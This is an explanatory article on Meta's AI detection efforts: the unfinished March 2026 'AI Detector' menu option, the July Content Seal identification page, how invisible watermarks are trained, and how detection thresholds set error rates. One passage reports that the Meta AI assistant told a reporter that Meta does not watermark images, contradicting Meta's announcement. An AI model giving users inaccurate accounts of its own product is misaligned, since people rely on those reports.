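# Meta's AI Detector: the feature reported for Meta AI in March 2026 and the image-checking tool released in July

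## The March 2026 report and the tool Meta released in July

In March 2026, an unfinished menu option named "AI Detector" appeared in Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. The option did not work, and Meta had not announced it. On 7 July 2026, Meta released a narrower tool, a public web page that checks whether an image carries the invisible watermark found in pictures from Meta's own image generator. The March option probably became this page, but no known statement from Meta connects the two.

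Meta AI is a chatbot that answers questions and makes or edits pictures on request. People use it in its own app, on meta.ai, and inside WhatsApp, Instagram and Facebook. It is easy to confuse with Muse, a personal agent Meta introduced on 8 September 2026 that can send email or book travel for its user. *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (Ortutay, 2026) describes Muse as a separate app that people can also message through WhatsApp. Muse did not replace the chatbot, and *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) still referred to the "Meta AI chatbot" in December.

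### How software recognises AI-made content

Software can recognise AI-made content by a watermark, by metadata, or by traces in the content itself.

An invisible watermark is a signal hidden in content that software can read but people do not notice. Meta (2025) explains in an engineering post on marking video that the technique subtly changes the pixel values of an image or the waveform of a recording. Since a screenshot copies what is on the screen, it can also copy the signal. However, someone has to add the watermark beforehand. A detector for one company's watermark therefore cannot identify a picture from another company's unmarked generator, or one that the same company generated before it began marking. SynthID, described in Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio*, is a watermark of this kind.

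Metadata is information stored in a file alongside the content but not visible in it, such as the camera model and date of a photograph. Adobe's programs attach it to AI-generated work. The main standard for AI-made material is C2PA Content Credentials, an open format for digitally signed records of a file's origin and editing history. Such a record can hold much more information than a watermark, but it is easier to lose. A screenshot, for example, is a new file and does not carry over the record, so Google's help page recommends checking metadata only in the original file.

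A classifier is a model that judges whether AI made a piece of content. It uses only the content itself, so it doesn't need a mark. Nvidia's Synthetic Video Detector is an example from summer 2026. According to the EBU, the association of Europe's public broadcasters, it looks for statistical traces that often occur in AI-generated video, scores each frame and gives an overall probability that the video is synthetic. In principle, this approach works on material from many generators, including those whose owners don't mark their output. However, the result is an estimate, and the EBU's trial of the demo version of Nvidia's detector gave mixed results.

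Each of these methods can make two kinds of error. A false positive is content that the tool wrongly reports as AI-made or as carrying the mark, such as a photographer's genuine picture reported as synthetic. A false negative is AI-made or marked content that the tool misses. Users can also misread a correct result from a watermark detector, because it tests for a mark and they usually want to know whether AI was involved. For example, if somebody uploads an AI-generated picture without a Meta watermark to a tool that reads only Meta's, "No Meta watermark" is a correct result, but the user would be wrong to conclude that no AI was involved. Meta acknowledges on a help page that some AI content lacks the information needed to identify it.

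### The option reported in March

The news of the AI Detector came from TestingCatalog, a publication that tracks changes to software platforms, which posted on X on 15 March 2026 that Meta was working on the feature for Meta AI. The post included a screenshot of the new entry in the chatbot's menu. Dataconomy's *Meta AI tests new built-in "AI Detector" for synthetic content* (2026) followed a day later and added that the feature was inactive on Meta's servers and that selecting the entry produced a broken link. Meta had made no official announcement and given no release date.

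TechBriefly published much the same account. Both articles are based on the TestingCatalog post, so they count as one piece of evidence. It is reasonably good evidence that somebody at Meta had begun to build a detection feature, but poor evidence of what the feature would do. Software companies often add a button to an interface before they have finished the service behind it, and some of those buttons never reach the public.

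Dataconomy could not tell whether the tool would examine text, images, audio, video or several of these. It was also unclear whether the tool would recognise content from any company's models or only from Meta's own. The method would depend largely on the answers. A tool for Meta's own images can rely on a watermark that Meta inserts when it generates them. A tool for text or pictures from any source would have to handle a lot of unmarked material, which would require a classifier, and a classifier's results are uncertain.

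Claims that the March feature rated content by percentage lack support. TestingCatalog's post contained the words "100% AI" and a robot emoji, but the words were part of the caption and may well be a joke. Neither Dataconomy nor TechBriefly mentions a score. The feature opened a broken link, so it could not have produced one, although its interface design might have included a sample score.

For comparison, Dataconomy noted that Google already offered a public detection tool for its chatbot, Gemini. According to the EBU, a user adds an image or video to the conversation and asks whether AI made it. An entry in Meta AI's menu suggested that Meta intended something similar.

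### The July launch

The tool Meta released in July was a by-product of a larger launch. Meta's *Introducing Muse Image and Muse Video* (2026), published on 7 July, presented the first image and video generators from Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's AI research division. Muse Image became available that day in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai, in Instagram Stories in the United States, and in WhatsApp in some countries. It was due to come to Facebook later. Meta only previewed Muse Video.

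The same post introduced Content Seal, Meta's invisible watermark. According to Meta, images that Muse Image creates in the Meta AI app and on meta.ai carry a hidden signal that stays intact "even when cropped, compressed, resized, or screenshotted". Meta's statement does not mention Instagram Stories or WhatsApp, where Muse Image was also available. A Reuters report on GDN Online goes further than Meta and describes the watermark as part of every image from Muse Image.

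Meta described the detector itself in one sentence of a post that it estimated would take 15 minutes to read. It said it was "previewing a detection tool" that people could use to check an image for Content Seal. On X the same day, Meta (2026) called it a "public identification tool" and said it was on a meta.ai page named "identification". The Verge's *Meta made its own AI detection system* described Content Seal as "basically a footnote" in the announcement. Public attention went elsewhere that week. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) reported criticism of a function that let users tag any adult's public Instagram account and put that person's likeness into a picture. Meta withdrew the function three days after the launch, according to the law firm CMS in *Meta's Muse image rollout shows why transparency matters in AI* (2026).

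Engadget's *Meta built an AI detection tool to ID images and video* is the most useful early account of the identification page because its reporter tried the page on fresh material. The page found the watermark in pictures that Muse Image had generated from scratch or only edited, and in screenshots of the reporter's images. It did not recognise images that earlier models had produced in older conversations with Meta AI. The reporter reached a daily limit on checks after a handful of uploads.

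According to Meta's page, a positive result means that somebody generated or edited the image with the Meta AI app or meta.ai. The result alone does not distinguish a real photograph with a small AI retouch from a wholly invented scene. Meta says a negative result makes it "unlikely" that the image passed through either service. That is too strong for pictures from before July 2026, because the tool did not recognise the older images in Engadget's trial, which had come from Meta AI. It is also too strong for some newer pictures. *Meta AI image detector fails to identify some of its own cropped AI images* (Vyas and Davis, 2026), a Reuters report, says that the tool missed some Muse Image pictures after cropping.

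Engadget's reporter also showed the assistant in the Meta AI app an image that the identification page had just recognised, and asked about it. The assistant replied that it could not tell for certain by looking and had no tool for detecting which AI model had made an image. It added that "Meta AI doesn't automatically watermark images", which contradicted what Meta had announced at the launch. Because a chatbot can be wrong about its own product, the reply is weak evidence about Meta's plans, but it does show that the assistant did not run the check when a user asked in the app. Engadget concluded that the detection function did not seem to be part of the app yet.

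### Whether the July page is the March feature

Several facts suggest that the March option and the July page are connected. Both belong to Meta AI and serve the same general purpose, and they are less than four months apart. The broken link is also consistent with a connection, because a menu entry that opens a web page will fail this way if the company has not yet published the page.

Some press coverage uses the March name for the July tool, but this is weak evidence that the two are the same. "AI detector" is the ordinary English term for any such tool, and journalists would have used it whether or not they knew of the March screenshot. Yildirim (2026) uses the name in a headline, *Meta's AI Detector Can't Detect Images It Generated Itself, Report Finds*. The Hungarian magazine PCWPlus, in *Gyerekjáték átverni a Meta MI-felismerőjét*, links the words "Meta AI Detector" directly to the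 identification page. Meta itself wrote of a "detection tool" and an "identification tool". In late July Reinisch, Meta's head of public policy for Europe, called it a "research demo" in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*.

TestingCatalog found a menu entry inside the chatbot, whereas the July tool was a separate page that the chatbot did not use. Meta may have planned a broader detector in March and then cut it down to the part that a watermark could support, or it may have meant the menu entry only as a shortcut to the page. The AI Detector may also have been a separate experiment that Meta dropped or has yet to release. The Verge describes the July release as a response to criticism from Meta's Oversight Board in March, but Meta could have been responding to that criticism and also building on work already under way.

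The two are probably connected. The most direct evidence would be the address behind the broken link, which neither Dataconomy nor TechBriefly gives. Without that address or a statement from Meta, findings about the July page should not be assumed to apply to the March feature. For example, Content Seal covers only Meta's own images, but the AI Detector might not have had the same limit.

### Changes between August and December

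The identification page checked images when it launched in July, and it later expanded. The EBU's overview of detectors, which appeared after 2 August, describes a page that accepts an image, video or audio file, or the public web address of one. Videos were limited to 50 MB, which the EBU thought might cause difficulty with high-quality footage. By 18 October, Tom's Guide's *Is that image real?* was describing it as a tool that checks whether AI has created or edited "files".

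The page accepts video, but how many videos it can recognise depends on how many carry the watermark. Meta said in July that it planned to extend Content Seal to video "soon", and the fact that the page accepts video suggests that Meta has at least begun. However, the EBU does not report a trial with videos from Meta's generator, and there is no published figure for how often the page finds the watermark in them.

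No known report from October to early December 2026 describes a working check inside the Meta AI chatbot, or an AI Detector entry that opens anything. Engadget's July test is still the best evidence, but it is five months old, and Meta could have changed the assistant without announcing it. The identification page is a better way to check an image than asking the assistant, unless the assistant visibly runs the check.

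It is also unclear whether the page is still a preview. Meta called it one at the launch and again when Reuters asked about the cropped images, and does not appear to have announced that the preview has ended. This makes some practical difference, because a company can change or withdraw a research demo more freely than a finished service.

Most recently, as Harrison Dupré reports, Instagram and Facebook announced on 2 December that realistic AI-generated images, video and audio must carry a label, and that Meta will limit the reach of such content when it detects that the label is missing. Meta's internal detection systems check for this, and according to the EBU they were in use before the public page existed.

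## How an invisible watermark is put into an image

Meta has not published the design of Content Seal. The company told Engadget that the version in Muse Image is proprietary and that it had released earlier versions of the technology as open source. Meta's launch post did not include the training method, error rates or size of the payload, the string of bits that a watermark carries.

The open versions are much better documented. They belong to Meta Seal, Meta's family of watermarking tools for images, video, audio and text. Anyone can download the models under the permissive MIT licence. For images, Watermark Anything, Video Seal and Pixel Seal mark a finished picture from any source, while Stable Signature, Dist Seal and WMAR mark a picture as a model generates it.

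Content Seal probably descends from this family, given what Meta told Engadget, but Meta may since have changed the networks, the payload or the stage at which it adds the mark. The open models show how Content Seal is likely to work, but their test scores don't measure Content Seal's performance.

### Marking a finished picture

Marking a finished picture takes two neural networks. The embedder adds the payload to the picture, and the extractor reads it back. Souček, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Seal*, trace this design to HiDDeN, a system from 2018. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2024), in *Watermark Anything with Localized Messages*, express the embedding step in a formula that, with a small change of notation, reads:

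x_w = x + α·δ(x, m)

Here x is the original picture, stored as red, green and blue values for each pixel, and m is the payload. The embedder computes δ, a pattern the same size as the picture with values between −1 and 1. The number α sets the strength of the mark, and x_w is the marked picture.

To make the pattern, the embedder described in *Video Seal* (Fernandez, Elsahar and colleagues, 2024) shrinks the picture to 256 × 256 pixels, then condenses it into a 32 × 32 grid whose cells each hold numbers describing one region. For every position in the payload, the embedder has two learned lists of 192 numbers, one for a 0 and one for a 1. It picks the list that matches each bit, averages the chosen lists and attaches the average to every cell of the grid. Further layers expand the grid into a pattern of 256 × 256 pixels, which the software enlarges to the picture's original size and adds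 to the picture. Every region therefore receives information about the whole payload, so no bit depends on a single spot.

The pattern depends on the picture as well as the payload, because people notice a small change in a clear sky more easily than in fur or leaves. Watermark Anything and Pixel Seal also multiply the pattern by a map that estimates how much each pixel can change before a person would notice. This makes the mark weaker in flat areas than along edges and in texture.

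Researchers often measure the change by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. A higher figure means the marked picture is closer to the original. Souček and colleagues report 48.9 dB for Pixel Seal on 1,000 pictures that Meta AI generated. On the usual scale of 0 to 255 for each colour value, this is a typical change of slightly less than 1.

The extractor needs only the picture being checked, not the original. It shrinks the picture to 256 × 256 pixels and outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each bit of the payload. Numbers above 0.5 count as a 1, and those below count as a 0. Bit accuracy is the share of bits that are correct. Guessing gets about half of them right, so a score of 0.5 means that the extractor has recovered nothing. To check only whether the mark is present, an operator can put the same payload into every picture and apply a statistical test to the number of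 matching bits.

Watermark Anything has an unusual extractor that scores each pixel for the presence of the mark and estimates the payload there, so it can show which part of a composite picture carries the mark. In a test by Sander and colleagues, it recovered on average 31 of 32 bits when the mark covered only a tenth of a small picture. This would be useful for a photograph in which AI had altered one corner, though Meta has not said that Content Seal can do the same.

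### Training the embedder and the extractor

Researchers train the two networks together rather than designing the pattern by hand. In each round of training, the embedder marks pictures with random payloads, the training software edits the marked pictures at random, and the extractor estimates each payload from the edited version. The software then compares the estimates with the true payloads and adjusts both networks slightly to reduce the error. Over many rounds, the embedder comes to produce patterns that survive the edits. For Pixel Seal, Souček and colleagues ran 600,000 rounds with 256 pictures in each.

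The choice of training edits matters because an extractor may fail on harsher ones. To train Video Seal, Fernandez and colleagues varied the brightness of pictures between half and double, rotated them by up to 10 degrees and saved them as JPEG files at quality settings from 40 to 80. They also cropped pictures to no less than 70% of each side, or about half of the area. *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance* (2026), a benchmark from October, found that Video Seal did no better than guessing when a crop left a quarter of the area.

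To adjust the embedder, the software has to calculate how a small change in each pixel would alter the error. JPEG compression makes this calculation fail because it rounds numbers off, so a small change may have no effect until it crosses a threshold. The researchers therefore run the real compression to produce the picture that the extractor sees, but calculate the adjustment as though a change made before compression would pass through it unaltered.

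The software adjusts the networks to reduce a single number, the loss. In the general form that Souček and colleagues give, it has three parts:

L = λ_msg·L_msg + λ_perc·L_perc + λ_adv·L_adv

The message loss, L_msg, measures errors in reading the payload. For a payload of n bits it is

L_msg = −(1/n) Σ [m_k log m̃_k + (1 − m_k) log(1 − m̃_k)]

where m_k is the true value of bit k and m̃_k is the extractor's estimate. If the true bit is 1, an estimate of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, an estimate of 0.5 adds 0.7, and an estimate of 0.1 adds 2.3. The formula thus penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

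The perceptual loss, L_perc, measures how much the marked picture differs from the original. In Video Seal it is the average squared difference between their pixels. The adversarial loss, L_adv, comes from a third network, the discriminator, which learns to tell marked pictures from unmarked ones. This loss falls when the discriminator mistakes a marked picture for an original. The weights, written λ, set how much each part counts. In Video Seal they are 1 for the message, 0.5 for the perceptual loss and 0.1 for the adversarial loss.

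These aims conflict because the perceptual loss is lowest with no watermark and the message loss is lowest with an obvious one. When Souček and colleagues gave the two losses equal weight, bit accuracy stayed at 0.5, which means the networks had learned nothing. They also considered the usual perceptual measures a poor guide to what people see, since an average squared difference treats a change in the sky the same as a change in foliage. Pixel Seal therefore drops the perceptual loss and relies on the discriminator to keep the watermark hidden.

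The order of training also matters. Souček and colleagues begin with a strong, visible pattern and train only to recover the payload. Once bit accuracy stops improving, they add the discriminator and gradually lower α from 1.0 to 0.2, then continue training at that final strength. When they started at 0.2, or used the discriminator from the beginning, bit accuracy again stayed at 0.5. Sander and colleagues had already used a similar sequence for Watermark Anything, where the PSNR of the images rose from about 25 dB after the first phase to about 38 dB after the second. The typical change to a colour value thus fell from roughly 14 steps to 3.

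### Invisibility, payload and robustness

A watermark designer wants a mark that people cannot see, that carries many bits and that survives editing. Improving one of these qualities usually worsens another. A stronger pattern is easier to read after compression but also easier to notice. Carrying more bits leaves less of the pattern for each one, so each bit is easier to lose.

The comparison by Souček and colleagues shows that designers have settled this in very different ways. The table gives their results for the 1,000 Meta AI pictures and includes two systems from outside Meta, TrustMark-P and InvisMark. The visibility score comes from a model that Meta's researchers trained on an internal user study. A score of 1 means 75% of observers would notice the difference from the original. The last column gives results after each picture was cropped, changed in brightness and compressed as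 a JPEG.

| System | Payload (bits) | PSNR (dB) | Visibility score | Bit accuracy, unedited | Bit accuracy, after combined edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark Anything | 32 | 41.4 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| Video Seal 0.0 | 96 | 53.7 | 1.07 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Video Seal 1.0 | 256 | 48.7 | 0.45 | 0.98 | 0.69 |
| TrustMark-P | 100 | 49.0 | 0.19 | 1.00 | 0.52 |
| InvisMark | 94 | 46.6 | 0.26 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
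| Pixel Seal | 256 | 48.9 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0.91 |

TrustMark-P has the least visible mark, but after the combined edits its extractor does little better than guessing. InvisMark scores slightly better than Pixel Seal on visibility and on bit accuracy after the combined edits, but its payload is little more than a third as long. The first version of Video Seal has the best PSNR and the worst visibility score, because its pattern is concentrated in small blemishes that are easy to see but barely affect an average over the whole picture. A high PSNR is therefore weak evidence that a watermark is invisible.

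Meta's researchers ran this comparison on their own system, so the October benchmark is a useful second source. Of the 25 image configurations tested, Pixel Seal at a strength of 0.15 had the highest combined score. It reached a PSNR of 48.3 dB and kept a bit accuracy of 0.988 (about three wrong bits in 256) after moderate JPEG compression. However, Pixel Seal worked well only within a narrow range of strengths.

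Designers can adjust the trade-off. During training, Souček and colleagues exaggerated the watermark in the pictures they showed to the discriminator, which made flaws easier to find and remove. With an exaggeration factor of 2.5, the PSNR on a set of real photographs rose from 47.0 to 50.1 dB, but bit accuracy after the combined edits fell from 0.94 to 0.86. With a factor of 0.5, which weakens the watermark in those pictures, accuracy rose to 0.96 and the PSNR fell to 46.2 dB.

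The number of bits a watermark needs depends on its purpose. Sander and colleagues consider 32 bits enough for most applications of Watermark Anything, because its extractor detects the mark without relying on the payload. Thirty-two bits can distinguish more than four billion messages. A longer payload can hold more detail about a picture's source, as well as spare bits for correcting errors.

The amount of usable information in a watermark depends on its accuracy as well as its number of bits. Fernandez and colleagues calculate this amount with a formula from information theory that discounts a payload for its errors. By that measure, 128 bits at an accuracy of 0.9 carry 68 bits of usable information, only a little more than the 58.8 from 64 bits at 0.99. Chunky Seal has a payload of 1,024 bits, four times that of Pixel Seal. In the October benchmark, its accuracy on one set of photographs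 fell to 0.789 after JPEG compression, against 0.980 for Pixel Seal. By the same formula, Chunky Seal would carry about 263 usable bits, only about a fifth more than Pixel Seal's 220. These figures are rough because the formula assumes independent errors.

Better methods can improve all of this at once. In 2024, Sander and colleagues described having to choose between carrying more than 100 bits and resisting cropping, but a year later Pixel Seal carried 256 bits and resisted cropping well. There may be room for much more improvement. *Optimizing and Securing the Modern Watermarking Channel for Images* (2026) argues that current systems use the space available for a watermark inefficiently. It presents a method, SNW, with about 2.5 times the capacity of Pixel Seal and comparable image quality.

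### Marking during generation

If a company publishes its image generator for others to run, users can switch off a separate embedder. *The Stable Signature* (2023) points out that in the open-source generator Stable Diffusion, users can do this by disabling one line of code. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to make the watermark part of the generator itself.

Many image generators first produce a latent, a compressed grid of numbers that represents the picture, and a network called the decoder then turns the latent into pixels. *The Stable Signature* trains only the decoder a little further, until every picture it produces carries a fixed payload. An extractor trained earlier reads this payload, as *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) explains. A company could give each group of users a decoder with a different payload and trace pictures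 back to the group.

Dist Seal, described in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues, January 2026), uses a trained embedder to add a 64-bit payload to the latent before the decoder turns it into a picture. The extractor still reads the finished pixels. In one test on an ordinary processor, the embedder took 3 milliseconds per image, compared with 63 for an equivalent embedder working on pixels, because a latent is much smaller than a picture.

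The latent mark was faster to add but less robust than the pixel mark. Its average bit accuracy across many kinds of edits was 95.2%, compared with 97.8% for the pixel mark. When several edits were combined, accuracy was 84.3% for the latent mark and 97.3% for the pixel mark. The researchers also tried using the same pattern for every picture, but its average accuracy was only 91.8%, so adapting the pattern to the picture helps the extractor as well as hiding the mark.

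Changing the latent can alter details of the picture, while a pixel watermark adds only a faint texture. The latent mark therefore had a lower PSNR, at 31.1 dB compared with 43.5 dB for the pixel mark. Rebuffi and colleagues consider the PSNR misleading here and prefer the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares a large set of generated pictures with a set of real ones. A lower FID is better, and it rose from 10.66 without a mark to 11.42 with the latent mark. Using FID is reasonable for pictures generated from scratch, since the user has no unmarked version to compare. It is less convincing for an edited photograph, because the owner has the original and may notice details that have changed for no reason.

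Rebuffi and colleagues also trained either the generator or its decoder to reproduce the embedder's marked output, so that watermarking no longer needed a separate embedder or took extra time. Average bit accuracy was 94.8% with the mark in the generator and 96.8% with the mark in the decoder. Training a decoder to imitate a pixel watermark worked much worse. Depending on the settings, the decoder either failed to learn the mark or learned it but produced considerably worse pictures. The researchers suggest that the decoder lacks the capacity to reproduce such a fine pattern.

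Further training of the generator can erase a watermark built into it, and anyone who can replace the decoder can remove a watermark built into the decoder. In both cases the payload is also fixed, so the company cannot give each picture or account its own number, as it could with a separate embedder.

WMAR is a different method for generators that build a picture from tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary of small visual elements. The model chooses tokens one after another, much as a language model chooses words. *Watermarking Autoregressive Image Generation* (Jovanović, Labiad and colleagues, 2025) adapts a text watermark to this process. The software uses a secret key to mark a quarter of the vocabulary as "green" and makes green tokens somewhat more likely at each step. To test a picture, the detector converts it back into tokens and counts the green ones. An unusually high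 count indicates the watermark. The watermark carries no payload, so the detector can show only whether it is present.

The difficulty is converting the picture back into tokens. When Jovanović and colleagues turned tokens into a picture and back again, only 66% of the tokens matched the originals, compared with 99.5% for text. Strong JPEG compression reduced the match for pictures to 31%, and mirroring the picture reduced it to almost zero. The researchers trained the decoder and a copy of the encoder to make the conversion more consistent, which generally raised the match for unedited pictures above 80%. They also added a second watermark that helps the detector undo flips, rotations and crops. At a threshold that would wrongly flag 1% of unmarked pictures, the full system detected between 97% and 100% of unedited marked pictures from three generators.

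### Where Content Seal might fit

Meta has not said whether it marks Muse Image pictures during or after generation. It promised Content Seal for the Meta AI app and meta.ai but did not mention Instagram Stories or WhatsApp. A watermark built into the model would appear wherever Meta used that model, whereas a separate embedder would work only in the services where Meta had installed it. The omission of Instagram Stories and WhatsApp is therefore evidence for a separate embedder, but it is weak because Meta may have delivered more than it promised, as the Reuters report on GDN Online suggests.

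Industry practice supports the same conclusion. Rebuffi and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, describe marking finished pixels as industry's preferred method and cite Meta's video system as an example. The main security argument for a built-in mark also matters less to a company that runs a generator on its own servers, because users cannot edit the code there.

Meta's launch post mentions "visual tokens for generation", which is some evidence for the other possibility because it would fit a generator of the kind that WMAR can mark. However, other kinds of image model use tokens too, and Meta has not published enough about Muse Image to show which kind it is. The best guess is still a separate embedder similar to Pixel Seal. Nothing public indicates the size of Content Seal's payload or what its bits mean.

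### Watermarking video on Meta's platforms

Meta has published more about its use of watermarks on video than about Content Seal. In a November 2025 engineering post, Meta described a system already in use on its platforms to detect AI-generated videos, establish who posted a video first, and identify the camera or software used to make it, such as Meta's Ray-Ban glasses. Meta named Video Seal as an example of current technology but did not say which model it runs.

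Video is harder to watermark than still images because it has many frames and because compression discards much of the detail that carries the watermark. The original Video Seal saves time by computing a pattern for every fourth frame and copying it to the next three. Its extractor averages its estimates over many frames. Pixel Seal speeds up the embedder by sharing part of the calculation between neighbouring frames. In tests on AI-generated content, Pixel Seal's bit accuracy fell to 0.86 for videos after video compression, but was 0.98 for still images after image compression.

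Meta first tried to run its embedder on graphics processors (GPUs), the usual hardware for neural networks. The GPUs for this service could not encode video, so the system had to send large frames back and forth between them and the ordinary processors (CPUs). Loading the model also took much of the total time, even though the model is small. Meta then tried CPUs alone, which at first took more than twice as long. After its engineers adjusted how the software divided the work and sampled the video, the delay was within 5% of the GPU version's. Meta could also run several jobs at once on the CPUs without slowing them down, so it chose CPUs as more efficient overall.

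The watermark also made videos larger, because compression works by removing predictable detail and a watermark adds detail that is hard to predict. In Meta's first version, a marked video needed about 20% more data for the same quality, so watching it would have used more bandwidth. Meta then began selecting which frames to mark. It says this greatly reduced the extra data and improved the picture, with little loss of bit accuracy, but it does not explain how the frames are selected. Those details would be useful because Souček and colleagues warn that marking only some frames can cause flicker and make the watermark more vulnerable to compression.

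Meta's engineers also had trouble with picture quality. They could see flaws in marked videos that scored well on VMAF and SSIM, two standard automatic measures of quality. They added a processing step, tried different settings, and had groups of people inspect the results. Similarly, the first Video Seal had a poor visibility score despite its high PSNR. Both cases suggest that claims of invisibility need to be tested with human viewers.

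Meta calls the finished system's speed, visual quality and bit accuracy "excellent", but does not publish the final bit accuracy, the number of videos the detector wrongly flags or the remaining increase in data. The 5% difference in speed is the only figure for the finished system. The 20% increase in data is for an earlier version that Meta later improved.

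## How the detector decides whether the mark is there

An extractor returns a string of bits for any picture, even one that has never passed through Meta's software, so the detector needs a rule to tell a recovered payload from a meaningless string. Meta has not disclosed Content Seal's rule, payload or threshold. But its researchers have published a standard test for their other watermarks, and the identification page probably uses a similar one.

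### From the upload to the answer

If every picture carries the same payload, the software compares the bits extracted from an upload with that payload and counts the matches. Suppose the payload is 10110010 and the extractor returns 10010011. The third and eighth bits are wrong, so six of the eight match. The result is positive if the count reaches a threshold the operator set in advance, and negative otherwise.

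The threshold has to allow for some wrong bits, because compression or cropping can corrupt part of a genuine payload. In one setting of *The Stable Signature*, a picture counts as marked when at least 41 of 48 bits match. The threshold also has to be high enough that unmarked pictures rarely reach it. An eight-bit payload is too short, since about one unmarked picture in seven would match six or more bits by chance.

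If Content Seal detects its mark without relying on a payload, as WMAR and Watermark Anything do, it still needs a threshold, but for a different score.

### How often an unmarked picture passes

In an unmarked picture, the extracted bits have no connection with the payload. Each bit has two possible values, so it matches by chance half the time, like a coin landing heads. The number of matches then follows the binomial distribution, which gives the probability of every possible number of heads in a series of tosses. The false positive rate is the upper tail of this distribution, meaning the total probability of all the counts at or above the threshold:

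FPR(τ) = P(M ≥ τ) = [C(n, τ) + C(n, τ + 1) + … + C(n, n)] / 2ⁿ

Here n is the number of bits, M is the number that match, and τ is the threshold. C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k positions out of n.

If the payload were 100 bits, a length chosen only for illustration, an unmarked picture would match 50 of them on average. It would match 60 or more about 2.8% of the time, which is far too often for a useful detector. If the operator required at least 70 matches, the false positive rate would be about 4 in 100,000. Requiring 80 would lower it to about 6 in 10 billion, roughly 70,000 times less.

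Such small rates matter because platforms handle so many pictures. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* gives the example of Facebook, where people upload billions of images a day. A false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 would produce millions of false detections daily, which the thesis calls unacceptable. In the 100-bit example, a threshold of 70 would wrongly flag about 39,000 of every billion unmarked pictures, while a threshold of 80 would flag about one in every two billion.

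The chance that a positive result is wrong depends on both the false positive rate and the share of pictures that carry the mark. Suppose 1 picture in 10,000 carries it and the detector finds them all. Among a billion pictures, it would correctly flag 100,000. With a threshold of 70, it would also flag about 39,000 unmarked ones, so 28% of its positive results would be wrong. That percentage is probably much lower on the identification page, because people tend to upload pictures they already suspect.

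A longer payload allows a more lenient threshold. To keep the false positive rate below one in a million, a detector must require 41 matching bits out of 48 (85%), 74 out of 100 (74%), or 167 out of 256 (65%). This helps systems such as Pixel Seal, which has a 256-bit payload, as long as the extra bits don't make each bit much harder to read.

A company might give different pictures different payloads, for example to trace a picture to an account. The detector then has to compare the extracted bits with every payload in use, and each comparison could produce a match by chance. According to *The Stable Signature*, the false positive rate rises roughly in proportion to the number of payloads. With the paper's 48-bit payloads, keeping that rate at one in a million requires at least 44 matching bits when 1,000 payloads are in use, compared with 41 for a single payload.

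With a million possible payloads of 100 bits each, a threshold of 70 matching bits would be useless, because an unmarked picture would match about 39 payloads by chance on average. Even at a threshold of 80, about 1 unmarked picture in 1,800 would match one. If Content Seal gives each account its own number, Meta therefore needs either a very strict threshold or a section of the payload that is the same in every picture.

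### Why a stricter threshold misses more pictures

Raising the threshold also makes the detector miss more marked pictures. If q is the bit accuracy that remains after editing, and errors in different bits are independent, the miss rate is the lower tail of another binomial distribution:

Miss rate(τ) = P(M < τ) = Σ C(n, k) qᵏ (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from 0 to τ − 1

The table applies this formula to the same 100-bit payload.

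| Bit accuracy after editing | Miss rate, 70 matches required | Miss rate, 80 matches required |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | less than 1 in 100 million | 0.08% |
| 0.80 | 0.6% | 44% |
| 0.70 | 45% | 98% |

At a bit accuracy of 0.90, the detector misses almost no more marked pictures with the stricter threshold than with the looser one. At 0.80, it is still reliable with the looser threshold but misses nearly half of the marked pictures with the stricter one. The change is abrupt because the number of matching bits is usually within a few bits of its average, so a small drop in the average can move most pictures from above the threshold to below it. A user could therefore find that the detector works well on lightly edited pictures but fails after only slightly more editing.

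*The Stable Signature* reports the same trade-off in tests of a real system. After researchers cropped marked pictures to a tenth of their area, the detector still recognised at least 90% of them at a false positive rate of one in a million, and 84% at one in a billion. At the stricter setting, it recognised 99% of unedited marked pictures but only 65% of those cropped, brightened and compressed.

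Average bit accuracy can hide differences between pictures. In the same research, some pictures, especially very uniform ones, were harder to mark, so their bit accuracy was below average even before editing. A drawing on a plain background might therefore fail a test that a detailed street scene passes easily.

The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. A false positive could lead people to dismiss a photographer's genuine work as AI-made. After a miss, the user gets no warning but can still look for other evidence. This is a good reason to keep false positives much rarer than misses, particularly if Meta also uses the detector to screen uploads to its platforms.

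### When the bits are not independent

The binomial formula assumes that each bit of an unmarked picture matches half the time and that the bits are independent. A neural network's outputs may not meet either condition. *The Stable Signature* reports that its extractor's outputs on unmarked pictures were "correlated and highly biased". Some bits came out as 1 much more often than 0, and some tended to change together.

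The false positive rate can rise sharply if the bits of an unmarked picture don't match independently and exactly half the time. If each bit matches 55% of the time instead of 50%, and 70 of 100 matches are required, the rate rises from about 4 in 100,000 to about 150 in 100,000, or 39 times as high. If each bit matches half the time but the bits match or fail in pairs, the 100 bits provide only as much evidence as 50 independent bits, and the rate rises to 330 in 100,000.

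The researchers corrected their extractor with a method called whitening. They ran the extractor on 10,000 unmarked pictures and measured the average of each output and how the outputs varied together. They then added a final layer that subtracts the averages and recombines the outputs so that they no longer vary together. This brings the bits closer to fair, independent coin tosses, although the bits may still depend on each other in ways that correlation doesn't measure.

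Bit accuracy alone is a poor guide to how well a detector works, because an extractor could read marked pictures almost perfectly and still find too many matches in unmarked ones. *Robust Watermarking Using Generative Priors Against Image Editing* (2024) makes this point and recommends that the match rate on unmarked pictures stay close to 0.5. In *The Stable Signature*'s comparison, HiDDeN read the payload slightly more accurately after editing, but its bits were not independent, so the researchers could not give it the same guarantee against false positives.

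An operator can also measure false positives by running the detector on pictures that cannot carry the mark. Meta could use photographs that people uploaded before Content Seal existed. But to confirm a rate as low as 6 in 10 billion with 95% confidence, it would need to check about 5 billion unmarked pictures without a single false positive. Researchers therefore usually calculate very low rates from the formula, which makes the formula's assumptions more important. Meta has published neither a calculated nor a measured false positive rate for Content Seal.

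### Using the identification page

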